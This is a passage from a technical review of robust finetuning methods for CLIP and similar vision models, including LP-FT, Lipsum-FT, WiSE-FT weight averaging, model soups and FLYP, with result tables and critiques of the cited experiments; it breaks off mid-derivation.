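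Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) independently repeated the comparison on three of the datasets with similar models in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, and got mixed results. LP-FT again did best on Living-17's shifted data, with 82.6% against 71.7% for full finetuning. On DomainNet, LP-FT and linear probing both scored about 80%, and full finetuning scored 45.2%. On the two CIFAR-10 shifts, full finetuning beat linear probing by 7.7 and 3.5 points, though Kumar and colleagues had found probing better on STL. LP-FT was 1.9 points behind full finetuning on one of these shifts and 0.4 ahead on the other.

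Trivedi and colleagues also needed very low learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, to get acceptable results from LP-FT. They conclude that limiting distortion helps but is not enough, since LP-FT trailed on several other measures, such as resistance to deliberately altered images. They point to a second cause, simplicity bias, which is the tendency of networks to rely on easy cues such as textures and backgrounds.

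### From linear models to deep networks

Two later analyses replace the linear network with an approximation that suits deep ones. It treats the network as nearly linear in its weights for small changes, an approach known as the neural tangent kernel. Both Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, and Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, arrive at an expression of this form for the change in the features of an image *u*:

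change in features of *u* ≈ η Σᵢ *K*(*u*, *x*ᵢ) *V*ᵀ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the training images *x*ᵢ. *V* is the head, *p*ᵢ is the list of predicted class probabilities, and *y*ᵢ is the list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. *K*(*u*, *x*ᵢ) measures how strongly training on *x*ᵢ affects the features of *u*. In the linear model it reduces to *x*ᵢ · *u*, which is zero for perpendicular inputs. In a deep network it can be nonzero when *u* is a sketch or a painting, which would explain why shifted features move almost as far as original ones.

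Ren and colleagues focus on the last factor. They call the average length of *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ at the start of finetuning the initial energy, and show that it limits how far the features can move. If a model gives 90% probability to the correct class and 10% to one other class, the length is 0.14. If it gives 90% to a wrong class and 10% to the correct one, the length is 1.27. Misclassified images therefore contribute most of the energy. Probing lowers the energy but rarely brings it near zero, so the perfect case in the LP-FT proof is rare in practice. The lowest energy is also not always best. When they finetuned an ImageNet model on STL, stopping probing before it converged gave higher final accuracy, because the features still needed to adapt somewhat.

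The size of the head also affects how much finetuning changes the features. A change in the features reaches the class scores through *V*, so when the head has larger weights, a smaller change in the features corrects the same mistake. Tomihari and Sato found that linear probing on RoBERTa, a language model, increased the norm of the head from about 1 to 25 on one dataset and 31 on another. When they rescaled the head before finetuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. Large heads also made the models overconfident, but rescaling the scores after training largely corrected this. Their analysis covers a single pass through the data, and they tested it only on language tasks.

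### Contrary evidence from CLIP

The theory's central prediction is that finetuning changes features more for original data than for shifted data. *Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) tested this by finetuning three of CLIP's Vision Transformers on ImageNet and on the photographs in DomainNet. Nam and colleagues measured the same distances as Kumar and colleagues, at several learning rates and training lengths. On ImageNet, the features moved about equally far for original and shifted images. On DomainNet, they moved further for shifted images, the reverse of the prediction. Nam and colleagues suggest that the theory's assumptions of a linear network and perpendicular shifted data don't hold for real models.

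They also finetuned from three different heads. The table gives their results for ViT-B/16, with original accuracy first and average accuracy on four shifted sets second.

| Model | DomainNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no training | 82.5% / 58.3% | 68.2% / 59.3% |
| Linear probing only | 86.0% / 47.5% | 78.6% / 54.4% |
| Full finetuning from a head of zeros | 87.7% / 53.0% | 83.1% / 55.6% |
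| Full finetuning from the probed head (LP-FT) | 86.7% / 46.0% | 82.1% / 53.3% |
| Full finetuning from the zero-shot head | 88.5% / 54.7% | 82.8% / 57.1% |

Of the three starting heads, the zero-shot head gave the best accuracy on shifted data and the probed head, used in LP-FT, gave the worst. The order was the same for the other two models on both datasets. LP-FT did reduce the movement of the features, as the theory predicts, but its accuracy on shifted data was still the lowest.

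The first two rows of the table suggest why. Both use the same image features, but replacing the zero-shot head with a probed one lowered shifted accuracy by 10.8 points on DomainNet and 4.9 on ImageNet. In the linear theory, good features and enough training data lead to a nearly ideal head, which works on shifted data too. With CLIP's features, a head fitted to photographs is evidently worse for paintings and sketches than one derived from text, and LP-FT starts its second stage from the fitted head.

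These results conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues on the same model. On the same four ImageNet shifts, LP-FT averaged about 60.5% in their experiments and 53.3% here, although accuracy on the original data differed by no more than half a point. Linear probing alone differed by 3.7 points, so part of the gap existed before the second stage. The second stage also lasted five epochs in their experiments and about ten here. LP-FT, which later trials of robust finetuning often use as a baseline, is thus as sensitive to its settings as full finetuning.

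### Starting from the zero-shot head

Kumar and colleagues suggested that finetuning CLIP could start from its zero-shot head, as Wortsman and colleagues were already doing. Such a head should have a low alignment error, like the starting value of 1.3 in the worked example. The minimum error that the theorem guarantees is then close to zero. The theorem is of little use in this case because the actual loss could still be large or small.

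Finetuning from the zero-shot head still lowers shifted accuracy, by 3.6 points on DomainNet and 2.2 on ImageNet in the table above. The deep-network analysis partly explains this. A zero-shot ViT-B/16 misclassifies almost a third of ImageNet's test images, and presumably a similar share of the training images, so plenty of energy remains to move the features. But the movement of features can't be all that mattered in these experiments, because LP-FT did worse on shifted data than finetuning from the zero-shot head, even though a probed head leaves less energy.

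The theory therefore applies best to models that have no ready-made classifier, such as the MoCo networks, where the practical choice is between a random head and a probed one. For CLIP, it is a reason to avoid a random head, but the benefit can be small. Nam and colleagues finetuned with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the Adam optimizer, a close relative of AdamW. Starting from the zero-shot head instead of an all-zero head improved their accuracy on shifted data by only 1.7 points on DomainNet and 1.5 on ImageNet.

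### Change in the link between images and text

Nam and colleagues propose that finetuning harms CLIP by weakening the connection between its image encoder and its text encoder. To measure this, they computed similarity scores between each image and 10,000 random strings of text, before and after finetuning. They call the average squared change in these scores the energy gap, which is unrelated to the initial energy of Ren and colleagues. Among several finetuning methods tested on DomainNet, those with a smaller energy gap kept a larger share of their original accuracy on shifted data.

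A correlation across a handful of methods is weak evidence, but they also intervened on the gap directly. Their method, Lipsum-FT, adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

penalty = (1 / 2*M*) Σₘ (new score with text *m* − old score with text *m*)²

The method draws a new random set of *M* texts at each step. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, this raised average accuracy on the four shifted sets from 57.1% to 62.7%, above the zero-shot model's 59.3%. Accuracy on the original data rose from 82.8% to 83.3%. On DomainNet, shifted accuracy rose from 54.7% to 59.1%, slightly above the zero-shot model's.

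This account overlaps with the older one because the energy gap also measures feature change. If finetuning changes an image's features by Δ, the image's score with a text embedding *g* changes by *g* · Δ. The energy gap is the average of (*g* · Δ)², so it gives more weight to changes in directions where text embeddings are large. Lipsum-FT therefore also preserves features, but mainly the ones that matter for matching images to text.

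Morelli and colleagues used a simpler penalty on the squared length of Δ, which treats all directions alike, and report that it recovers most of the lost robustness. To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the features into many separate components, such as "ladder" or "red paint". After ordinary finetuning, 19% of the zero-shot model's components remained in use, compared with 67% when the penalty was added.

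## Trials of averaging the zero-shot and finetuned weights

Penalties such as the one in Lipsum-FT limit how far a model changes during training. Wortsman and colleagues proposed WiSE-FT ("weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning") alongside their learning-rate sweep. This method finetunes the model as usual, then undoes part of the change.

### The method

A practitioner first finetunes the zero-shot model in the ordinary way, which turns its weights θ₀ into new weights θ₁. The second step averages every weight with its old value:

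θ(*a*) = (1 − *a*)θ₀ + *a*θ₁

The mixing coefficient *a* runs from 0, the zero-shot model, to 1, the finetuned model. If finetuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, then the averaged weight at *a* = 0.5 is 0.25. The result is a single network the same size as the finetuned model, so it runs no slower. Trying another value of *a* requires averaging the weights and testing again, but no training.

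After linear probing, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Only the head differs between the models, so both compute the same features *v* for an image, and

((1 − *a*)*W*₀ + *a**W*₁)*v* = (1 − *a*)*W*₀*v* + *a**W*₁*v*.

Averaging the outputs of several classifiers is an old technique that usually improves accuracy, so it is no surprise that this works.

Full finetuning is different because the layers multiply one another's weights. For example, a tiny network that computes *v* × *B* × *x*, where *v* and *B* are its weights, outputs *x* both when *v* = *B* = 1 and when *v* = *B* = −1. Averaging those two sets of weights gives *v* = *B* = 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Real networks fail in much the same way. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier work in which the average of two networks trained from different random weights did no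 better than a random classifier.

Averaging can succeed when two networks share part of their training. Researchers call two sets of weights linearly mode connected if accuracy stays high along the whole straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues tested a version of this for zero-shot and finetuned CLIP. Using the finetuned model on a random fraction *a* of the images and the zero-shot model on the rest would give an accuracy of (1 − *a*) times the zero-shot accuracy plus *a* times the finetuned accuracy. Averaging the two models' weights in the same proportions gave at least this accuracy at every *a*, on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets.

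They have no full explanation for this, but they prove that if a network's outputs change linearly as its weights move from θ₀ to θ₁, averaging the weights is again the same as averaging the outputs. Neural tangent kernel analyses of finetuning use this linear approximation. It may be roughly right for the small changes that finetuning makes, but the two kinds of average give different results in practice.

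### From the zero-shot model to the finetuned one

Each value of *a* gives one accuracy on the original data and one on the shifted data. These pairs trace a curve between the zero-shot and finetuned models. The table lists points on the curve for ViT-L/14@336px.

| *a* | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 73.3% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.35 | 85.7% | 77.4% |
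| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.65 | 87.1% | 75.5% |
| 0.8 | 86.9% | 73.3% |
| 1 (full finetuning) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

At *a* = 0.5, the averaged model beats the finetuned one by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 8.3 points on shifted data. It also beats both models on each of the five shifted sets, though it leads the zero-shot model by only 0.4 points on ImageNet-R. Even at *a* = 0.8, which keeps most of the finetuning, the averaged model recovers all the accuracy that finetuning lost on shifted data.

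Averaging recovers only part of the zero-shot model's effective robustness. The averaged model scores 86.8% on ImageNet and 79.5% on ImageNet-V2. Andreassen and colleagues' line predicts 77.7% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so the averaged model's effective robustness is 1.8 points, compared with about −0.1 for the finetuned model and 5.8 for the zero-shot model.

The best *a* is 0.35 for shifted data and between 0.6 and 0.7 for ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when a user knows nothing about the target data. At 0.5, this model's accuracy is within half a point of its best on both measures, but some other models lose more. The table gives ImageNet accuracy first and average shifted accuracy second. BASIC-L is a larger Google model of the same general kind as CLIP.

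| Model | Zero-shot | Full finetuning | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| Vision Transformer pretrained on JFT | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

At *a* = 0.5, ALIGN and the JFT model lose about 2 points of ImageNet accuracy, and BASIC-L scores slightly below its zero-shot model on shifted data. A better *a* recovers most of these losses. The JFT model scores 85.2% on ImageNet and 72.0% on shifted data at *a* = 0.8, and BASIC-L scores 87.5% and 85.0% at *a* = 0.2. Averaging therefore works well for all four models, but the best *a* differs between them.

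### Compared with other settings

No single setting in the ViT-B/16 sweep matched the curve from averaging. At *a* = 0.5, WiSE-FT beats the default finetuning run by 9.2 points on shifted data, but it beats the run with a tenfold lower learning rate by perhaps a point. A better learning rate could therefore provide much of the benefit, though a user would have needed shifted data to know which rate was better.

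Only one alternative reached the curve, and it also averages weights. An exponential moving average updates a running average μ after every training step:

μ ← βμ + (1 − β)θ

If the moving average μ starts at the zero-shot weights, they still make up a fraction β*ᵀ* of it after *T* steps. After 25,000 steps, that fraction is 8% with β = 0.9999 and 78% with β = 0.99999. This is the same as applying WiSE-FT to an average of the finetuned weights, with *a* = 0.92 or 0.22, so it is unsurprising that μ follows the WiSE-FT curve.

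A moving average did less well in a later test. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) finetuned CLIP on DomainNet's sketches and tested it on photographs, paintings and clip art. The moving average improved accuracy on sketches, but neither it nor any other method in the comparison matched the zero-shot model on the other styles.

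### Six further shifts

Wortsman and colleagues also tried WiSE-FT on six shifts unrelated to the five ImageNet sets. They trained only the head for the two video sets and finetuned the whole model for the others.

| Shifted test set | Zero-shot | Finetuned | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 |
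| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (a second re-creation of CIFAR-10's test set) | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| FMoW (worst region) | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

WiSE-FT's largest gains over finetuning are on the video sets, at 9.0 and 23.2 points, but they only recover some of what finetuning lost, and the zero-shot model without finetuning does better still. The gains of 3.5 points on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam are more interesting, because the zero-shot model is poor at both tasks and averaging in its weights still helped. Performance on the original data fell by only 0.3 points on FMoW and rose by 3.7 on iWildCam.

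### Why the average beats both models

Wortsman and colleagues' explanation is that the zero-shot and finetuned models make different mistakes and that each is more confident where it performs better. They tested this only for linear probing, where averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the two models' scores.

The two models often disagreed on images that one of them got right. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. The finetuned head had the larger gap on ImageNet, and the zero-shot head had the larger gap on shifted data. When the models disagree, averaging usually keeps the answer of the one with the larger gap. Suppose the zero-shot model gives a sketch 9 for "lemon" and 5 for "tennis ball", while the finetuned model gives it 6 and 7. The averages are 7.5 and 6, so the combined answer is "lemon", the zero-shot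 model's choice. On every shifted set except ImageNet-V2, the zero-shot head overrode the finetuned one more often than the reverse.

A further experiment supports the idea that averaging helps because the models make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of EfficientNet-B6, a convolutional network that was never part of CLIP. Alone, EfficientNet-B6 scored 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% on the shifted sets. An equally weighted average scored 86.2% on ImageNet and 75.9% on the shifted sets, the latter higher than either model alone. Averaging outputs evidently doesn't require one model to be derived from the other, although averaging weights does.

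Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that WiSE-FT also correctly classifies many images that both the zero-shot and finetuned models get wrong, which this explanation doesn't account for. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the percentage of such images was larger than WiSE-FT's net gain in accuracy over the better of the two models.

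Lin and colleagues give the example of a brown dog on grass, with three possible classes. One model associates grass with cows and gives "dog" 0.4, "cow" 0.6 and "camel" 0. The other associates brown fur with camels and gives "dog" 0.4, "cow" 0 and "camel" 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average gives "dog" 0.4 and the other two classes 0.3 each, so "dog" wins. Each model relies partly on an accidental cue, and averaging weakens the effect of cues that the models don't share. Lin and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that this should happen when there are many such cues.

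Lin and colleagues' account works best when the two models' scores are on a similar scale, and they found that the finetuned model is far too confident on shifted data. This is compatible with Wortsman and colleagues' seemingly opposite measurements, because a model can be less confident than another and still be too confident for its own accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues also measured heads, and a fully finetuned encoder may behave differently. Lin and colleagues then finetuned with techniques that reduce overconfidence, such as label smoothing, before averaging. This added about 1.9 points to WiSE-FT's average on the five shifted sets, which is decent evidence that overconfidence had been lowering that average.

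### The missing gain on iWildCam and FMoW

Goyal and colleagues applied the same averaging to CLIP's ViT-B/16. They tried ten values of *a* and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on validation images from the original distribution. The table lists accuracy on the original distribution first and on shifted data second.

| Finetuning method | ImageNet | ImageNet, averaged | iWildCam | iWildCam, averaged |
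|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.9 / 57.2 | 80.0 / 58.3 | 44.5 / 31.1 | 45.5 / 31.7 |
| Full finetuning | 81.4 / 54.8 | 82.5 / 61.3 | 48.1 / 35.0 | 48.1 / 35.0 |
| Full finetuning with a penalty on weight changes | 81.6 / 57.9 | 82.2 / 58.9 | 48.6 / 35.3 | 48.6 / 35.3 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.1 / 61.8 | 49.7 / 34.7 | 50.2 / 35.7 |

On ImageNet, averaging raised the shifted accuracy of full finetuning by 6.5 points. It added only about 1 point to the penalised model and to LP-FT, which had lost less to begin with. On iWildCam, full finetuning scored the same with and without averaging, presumably because the selection rule chose *a* = 1, which means no averaging. On FMoW, Goyal and colleagues saw no gain for any of these methods.

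The selection rule may be the cause. It would rule out a value of *a* that helps on shifted data but slightly hurts on original data, which is what *a* = 0.5 did on FMoW for Wortsman and colleagues. But the rule doesn't explain the iWildCam result as easily, because *a* = 0.5 had raised their score on original data there from 52.1 to 55.8, and a search on original validation data should have found a gain that large. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, whose main model is also ViT-B/16, used a fixed *a* of 0.5 and found that WiSE-FT helped on DomainNet but not on iWildCam.

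The remaining possible explanations are the models and the finetuning recipes. Wortsman and colleagues used the much larger ViT-L/14@336px, whose zero-shot score on new cameras was 15.5, compared with 11.0 for ViT-B/16. Both scores are low, but the larger model's zero-shot weights may have contributed more to the average. Goyal and colleagues also searched over learning rates and stopped training early, whereas the default recipe of Wortsman and colleagues fixes both the learning rate and the training length. If the default run was too long for iWildCam, averaging would have reversed some of the overfitting that early stopping prevents. Nobody has separated these explanations, which would require finetuning both models with the same recipe and scoring them at every *a*. So far, the gain on WILDS has been shown with only one model and recipe, whereas several groups have reproduced the gain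 on ImageNet.

### When the path has a barrier

Averaging can also fail on the ImageNet shifts. In *Unveiling CLIP Dynamics*, Abdollahpourrostam, Sanyal and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) looked for barriers between zero-shot and finetuned CLIP models, meaning stretches of the path between two models where the loss rises well above its starting value. They found larger gains in shifted accuracy when there was no barrier. Smaller learning rates and training without data augmentation consistently gave lower errors on shifted data.

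In a follow-up, *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, Abdollahpoorrostam (2024) averaged each of nine CLIP models finetuned on ImageNet with its zero-shot version and tested the averages on ImageNet-A. For some, no average beat the zero-shot model. In two of these, setting a random half of the weights in certain layers to zero before averaging prevented the collapse in accuracy, which suggests that a few layers can make every average fail.

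This small study used only one shifted test set, but it qualifies Wortsman and colleagues' suggestion that WiSE-FT users can tune only *a* instead of searching over many settings. That worked for their default learning rate. It can't work for a finetuned model whose accuracy never rises above the starting point as its weights move toward the zero-shot weights, so the finetuning settings still matter.

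### A separate weight for each image

WiSE-FT uses the same *a* for every image. In *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) instead run the zero-shot and finetuned models and average their predicted probabilities, using a weight chosen for each image.

Their method first collects the training images that the finetuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong, and stores their features. For a new image, it computes the distance *d* to this collection, using a near neighbour instead of the nearest one so that a single mislabelled image does little harm. The finetuned model's share is then

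share = 1 / (1 + exp((*d* − *c*) / *s*)),

where *c* and *s* are constants tuned on original validation data. With *c* = 1.5 and *s* = 0.6, the share is 84% at a distance of 0.5 and 46% at 1.6. The closest test images were mostly of species that are hard to tell apart, such as newts, where ImageNet's labels teach CLIP something new. The farthest included tattoos, cartoons and sketches.

| ViT-B/16, fully finetuned | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
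|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 81.3% | 53.7% |
| Average of weights | 82.5% | 60.6% |
| Average of outputs | 82.2% | 60.2% |
| Separate weight for each image | 82.3% | 61.8% |

Blending the zero-shot and finetuned models worked much better than choosing one of them for each image. When Zhu and colleagues used a detector to make that choice, the best versions reached only 58.4% accuracy on shifted data, no better than the zero-shot model.

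The advantage over WiSE-FT is less clear. Zhu and colleagues emphasise the 1.6-point gain over averaging outputs, but the gain over averaging weights is 1.2 points, and even that depends on *a*, which they chose by accuracy on ImageNet validation data. In Wortsman and colleagues' results for an almost identical finetuned model, *a* = 0.7 gives 82.6% and 60.6%, much like the weight average in the table, while *a* = 0.6 gives 82.4% and 61.9%, which matches the per-image method. ImageNet accuracy is nearly the same at both values, so validation data is little help in choosing between them. The per-image method may be a good way around this problem, but it doubles the computation needed to classify an image, and a slightly lower *a* would have done as well here.

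### Averaging several finetuned models

Model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, average many finetuned models instead of mixing in the zero-shot one. The models share the same pretrained starting weights but are finetuned with different settings. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) describes two kinds. A uniform soup averages all the models. A greedy soup adds them one at a time, from highest validation accuracy to lowest, and keeps each only if the soup's accuracy rises.

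Aminbeidokhti and colleagues use a formula from earlier work to explain when this helps. For *M* models, the expected error on shifted data is roughly

bias² + variance / *M* + covariance × (*M* − 1) / *M*,

plus a term that grows as the models' weights move apart. The variance measures how much predictions change from run to run, and the covariance measures how far the runs change together. If four models vary independently, averaging cuts the variance to a quarter. If they all vary in the same way, the two terms add up to the original variance and averaging gains nothing. Soups therefore need models that differ in their predictions but remain close in their weights.

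Goyal and colleagues list a soup (weight average) of more than 70 models that reached a macro F1 of 57.6 at iWildCam's original cameras and 43.3 at new ones. An ordinary finetuned model of the same type scored 55.8 and 41.4. The soup's gains of 1.8 and 1.9 points are modest for so many training runs, and the gain at the original cameras is no larger than the stated uncertainty.

Roschkowski reduces the compute needed for soups by training only adapters, small networks that adjust the features of a frozen image encoder. One version averages six adapters, each trained with different settings on four images per class. The six can be merged into one wider adapter, so the soup still needs only a single pass.

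| ViT-L/14@336px | Zero-shot | Average single adapter | Soup of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.5% | 77.5% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9% | 71.3% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 61.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 75.3% | 76.5% |

The soup beats the average adapter on every set, but it stays below the zero-shot model on all the shifted sets except ImageNet-V2. Averaging finetuned models removes errors that differ between runs, but it can't remove a loss of accuracy that all the runs share. WiSE-FT may do better on such losses because it includes the zero-shot model, which doesn't have them.

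WiSE-FT remains a standard baseline, but its apparent gain depends on which published finetuning result it is compared with. In 2026, Morelli and colleagues listed it at 64.4% accuracy on four shifted sets. Comparing that with Kim and colleagues' finetuned model, listed beside it, suggests a gain of 5.3 points. The gain was 9.5 points over the finetuned model that Wortsman and colleagues averaged. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that averaging would add less to the better of the two finetuned models, but Morelli and colleagues' comparison doesn't include that test.

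## Trials of finetuning with the pretraining loss

WiSE-FT modifies the model after finetuning, while Goyal and colleagues changed the finetuning itself. CLIP was pretrained to match images with captions, so they turned the labels of a new task into captions and finetuned with the same loss. They named this FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain". They claim that it beats more complicated methods, though not that the idea is new, and they want it to become the standard way to finetune zero-shot models.

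### Captions made from labels

FLYP puts each image's class name into a randomly chosen template, such as "a photo of a {label}". A batch of *B* labelled images thus becomes a batch of *B* image-caption pairs. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the cosine similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, multiplied by CLIP's scaling factor, the loss is

loss = −Σᵢ log [exp *s*(*i*, *i*) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*i*, *j*)] − Σᵢ log [exp *s*(*i*, *i*) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*j*, *i*)].

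The first half of the loss trains the model to match images to captions, and the second half trains it to match captions to images, as in pretraining. Finetuning updates both encoders, and the finished model classifies images the same way a zero-shot model does.

Ordinary full finetuning minimises cross-entropy on a classifier head. For an image with features *v* and correct class *y*, that loss is

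loss = −log [exp(*w*ᵧ · *v*) / Σₖ exp(*w*ₖ · *v*)],

where *w*ₖ is the head's row of weights for class *k* and the sum runs over every class.

The formulas look alike, but on ImageNet cross-entropy compares each image in a batch with all 1,000 classes, while FLYP compares it only with the captions in the batch. A batch of 512 random ImageNet images covers about 400 classes. FLYP also matches each caption to the images in the batch, which cross-entropy does not do. A classification head has separate weights for each class, whereas FLYP's text encoder computes all the class embeddings from shared weights, so an update for one breed of terrier also shifts the embeddings of other breeds.

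About 40% of the images in such a batch share their class with another image. FLYP treats the other image's caption as a wrong answer, even though it names the right class.

### Results on ImageNet

Goyal and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on validation images from the original distribution and used the shifted sets only for final testing. On ImageNet, they tried learning rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ with two strengths of weight decay, and they report 95% confidence intervals over five runs. Full finetuning started from the zero-shot head. The table shows ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on the five shifted sets.

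| Method | ImageNet | Shifted | ImageNet, weights averaged | Shifted, weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 58.7% | – | – |
| Full finetuning | 81.4% | 54.8% | 82.5% | 61.3% |
| LP-FT | 81.8% | 60.5% | 82.1% | 61.8% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.2% | 82.9% | 63.2% |

FLYP beats full finetuning by 1.2 points on ImageNet and 5.4 on shifted data. The intervals are at most 0.1 points either way, so chance doesn't explain the lead, but the coarse grid of learning rates might explain some of it. ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to the best rate for shifted data, so using it to choose among three widely spaced rates could easily favour one method over another.

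FLYP beat full finetuning on all five shifted sets, by 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2 and 10.3 on ImageNet-A. It was less accurate than the zero-shot model on two of the sets, scoring 71.4% compared with 77.7% on ImageNet-R and 1.9 points lower on ImageNet-A. Its average was still higher than the zero-shot model's because of its gains on the other three sets.

Without weight averaging, FLYP was slightly less accurate on shifted data than LP-FT, which trains the head first to limit distortion of the features. FLYP was more accurate only after averaging with the zero-shot weights. Averaging also reduced its advantage over full finetuning from 5.4 points to 1.9, and more than half of the remaining advantage came from ImageNet-A. Averaging after training can therefore recover much of the accuracy on shifted data that FLYP protects during training.

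One of the results for averaged models appears to be wrong. The main results give a shifted accuracy of 58.9% for full finetuning with a penalty on weight changes, and the earlier comparison of averaged models uses the same figure. But 58.9% is the method's score on ObjectNet alone, and its mean score across the five shifted datasets is 61.4%. Averaging models therefore raised this method's shifted accuracy by about 3.5 points, not 1.

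### Results on iWildCam and FMoW

On the two WILDS datasets, FLYP's lead on shifted data is much smaller, and the intervals are wider. The scores below are macro F1 for iWildCam and accuracy for FMoW, with FMoW's shifted score taken from the worst region. None of these models uses weight averaging.

| Test data | Full finetuning | With a penalty on weight changes | LP-FT | FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
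| iWildCam, original cameras | 48.1 ± 0.5 | 48.6 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.5 | 52.2 ± 0.6 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 35.0 ± 0.5 | 35.3 ± 0.3 | 34.7 ± 0.4 | 35.6 ± 1.2 |
| FMoW, original | 68.5 ± 0.1 | 68.6 ± 0.1 | 68.4 ± 0.2 | 68.6 ± 0.2 |
| FMoW, shifted | 39.2 ± 0.7 | 39.4 ± 0.6 | 40.4 ± 1.0 | 41.3 ± 0.8 |

FLYP is clearly better on images from iWildCam's original cameras, where it beats LP-FT by 2.5 points. On images from new cameras, its 0.6-point lead over full finetuning is within the uncertainty of about 1.3 points. On FMoW's shifted images, FLYP's 2.1-point lead over full finetuning is larger than the noise, but its 0.9-point lead over LP-FT isn't. With weight averaging, the difference between FLYP and LP-FT at iWildCam's new cameras is borderline (37.1 ± 1.2 against 35.7 ± 0.4).

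Goyal and colleagues report that finetuning with the pretraining loss gives an average gain of 4.2 points over full finetuning across seven shifted test sets. The seven gains add up to 29.7 points, of which 27 come from the five ImageNet sets. Without weight averaging, the average gain over LP-FT across the same sets is almost exactly zero.

On the larger ViT-L/14@336px, FLYP with weight averaging scored 59.9 on images from iWildCam's original cameras and 46.0 on images from new ones. The soup of more than 70 models had scored 57.6 and 43.3. FLYP needed far less training, but it used a slightly different version of the model, chosen to get the highest possible score, so its lead may not be due entirely to the loss.

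FLYP also did well with few labels. On ImageNet with four labelled images per class, its shifted accuracy after averaging was 1.5 points higher than LP-FT's, and with 16 images per class it was 0.8 points higher. On Rendered SST2, where the model judges the sentiment of a sentence shown as a picture, FLYP scored 68.0% with 32 images per class, while LP-FT scored 63.6%.

### Which parts of the method matter

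Goyal and colleagues changed one part of FLYP at a time to find out where the gains came from. The table shows how many points accuracy fell with each change.

| Change to FLYP | Dataset | Original score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy over all class prompts, both encoders trained | iWildCam | −2 | −0.6 |
| Text encoder frozen | iWildCam | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| Cross-entropy added to the contrastive loss | iWildCam | −2.6 | −0.5 |
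| Captions of the same class masked | PatchCamelyon | −1.3 | – |
| One prompt template instead of 80 | ImageNet | no change | no change |
| Batch half the size | ImageNet | about the same | −1 |
| Batch half the size | FMoW | – | −0.5 |

On ImageNet, cross-entropy with trained text embeddings did much worse than FLYP, and FLYP itself did worse with its text encoder frozen. So neither updating the text encoder nor using the contrastive loss is enough by itself to match FLYP's results. Prompt variety doesn't explain them either, since a single template worked as well as 80.

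The iWildCam scores at new cameras are too inconsistent to support finer conclusions. Unmodified FLYP, the baseline in the experiment with added cross-entropy, scores 38.1 at new cameras there but 35.6 in the main results. This 2.5-point difference is larger than any of the three drops at new cameras in the table. The drops at the original cameras are easier to trust.

Halving the batch has two effects that the test doesn't separate. A batch of 256 covers about 226 ImageNet classes, so each image is compared with fewer wrong captions. If the number of epochs stayed the same, training also took twice as many steps, and the weights could move further from their starting values. The extra steps could lower accuracy on shifted data under any loss.

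Goyal and colleagues were most surprised that masking lowered accuracy on PatchCamelyon, a dataset of tissue patches that either contain tumour or don't. With only two classes, half the captions in a batch name the correct class for any given image. Masking removes these captions from the loss, and accuracy fell even though treating them as wrong answers seems wasteful. The researchers take this as a sign that finetuning should match pretraining exactly.

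The formula suggests a simpler explanation. PatchCamelyon has one template, so all captions of a class are identical. Let *z*ₖ be an image's score for class *k* and *n*ₖ the number of images of that class in the batch. The image-to-caption half of the loss is then

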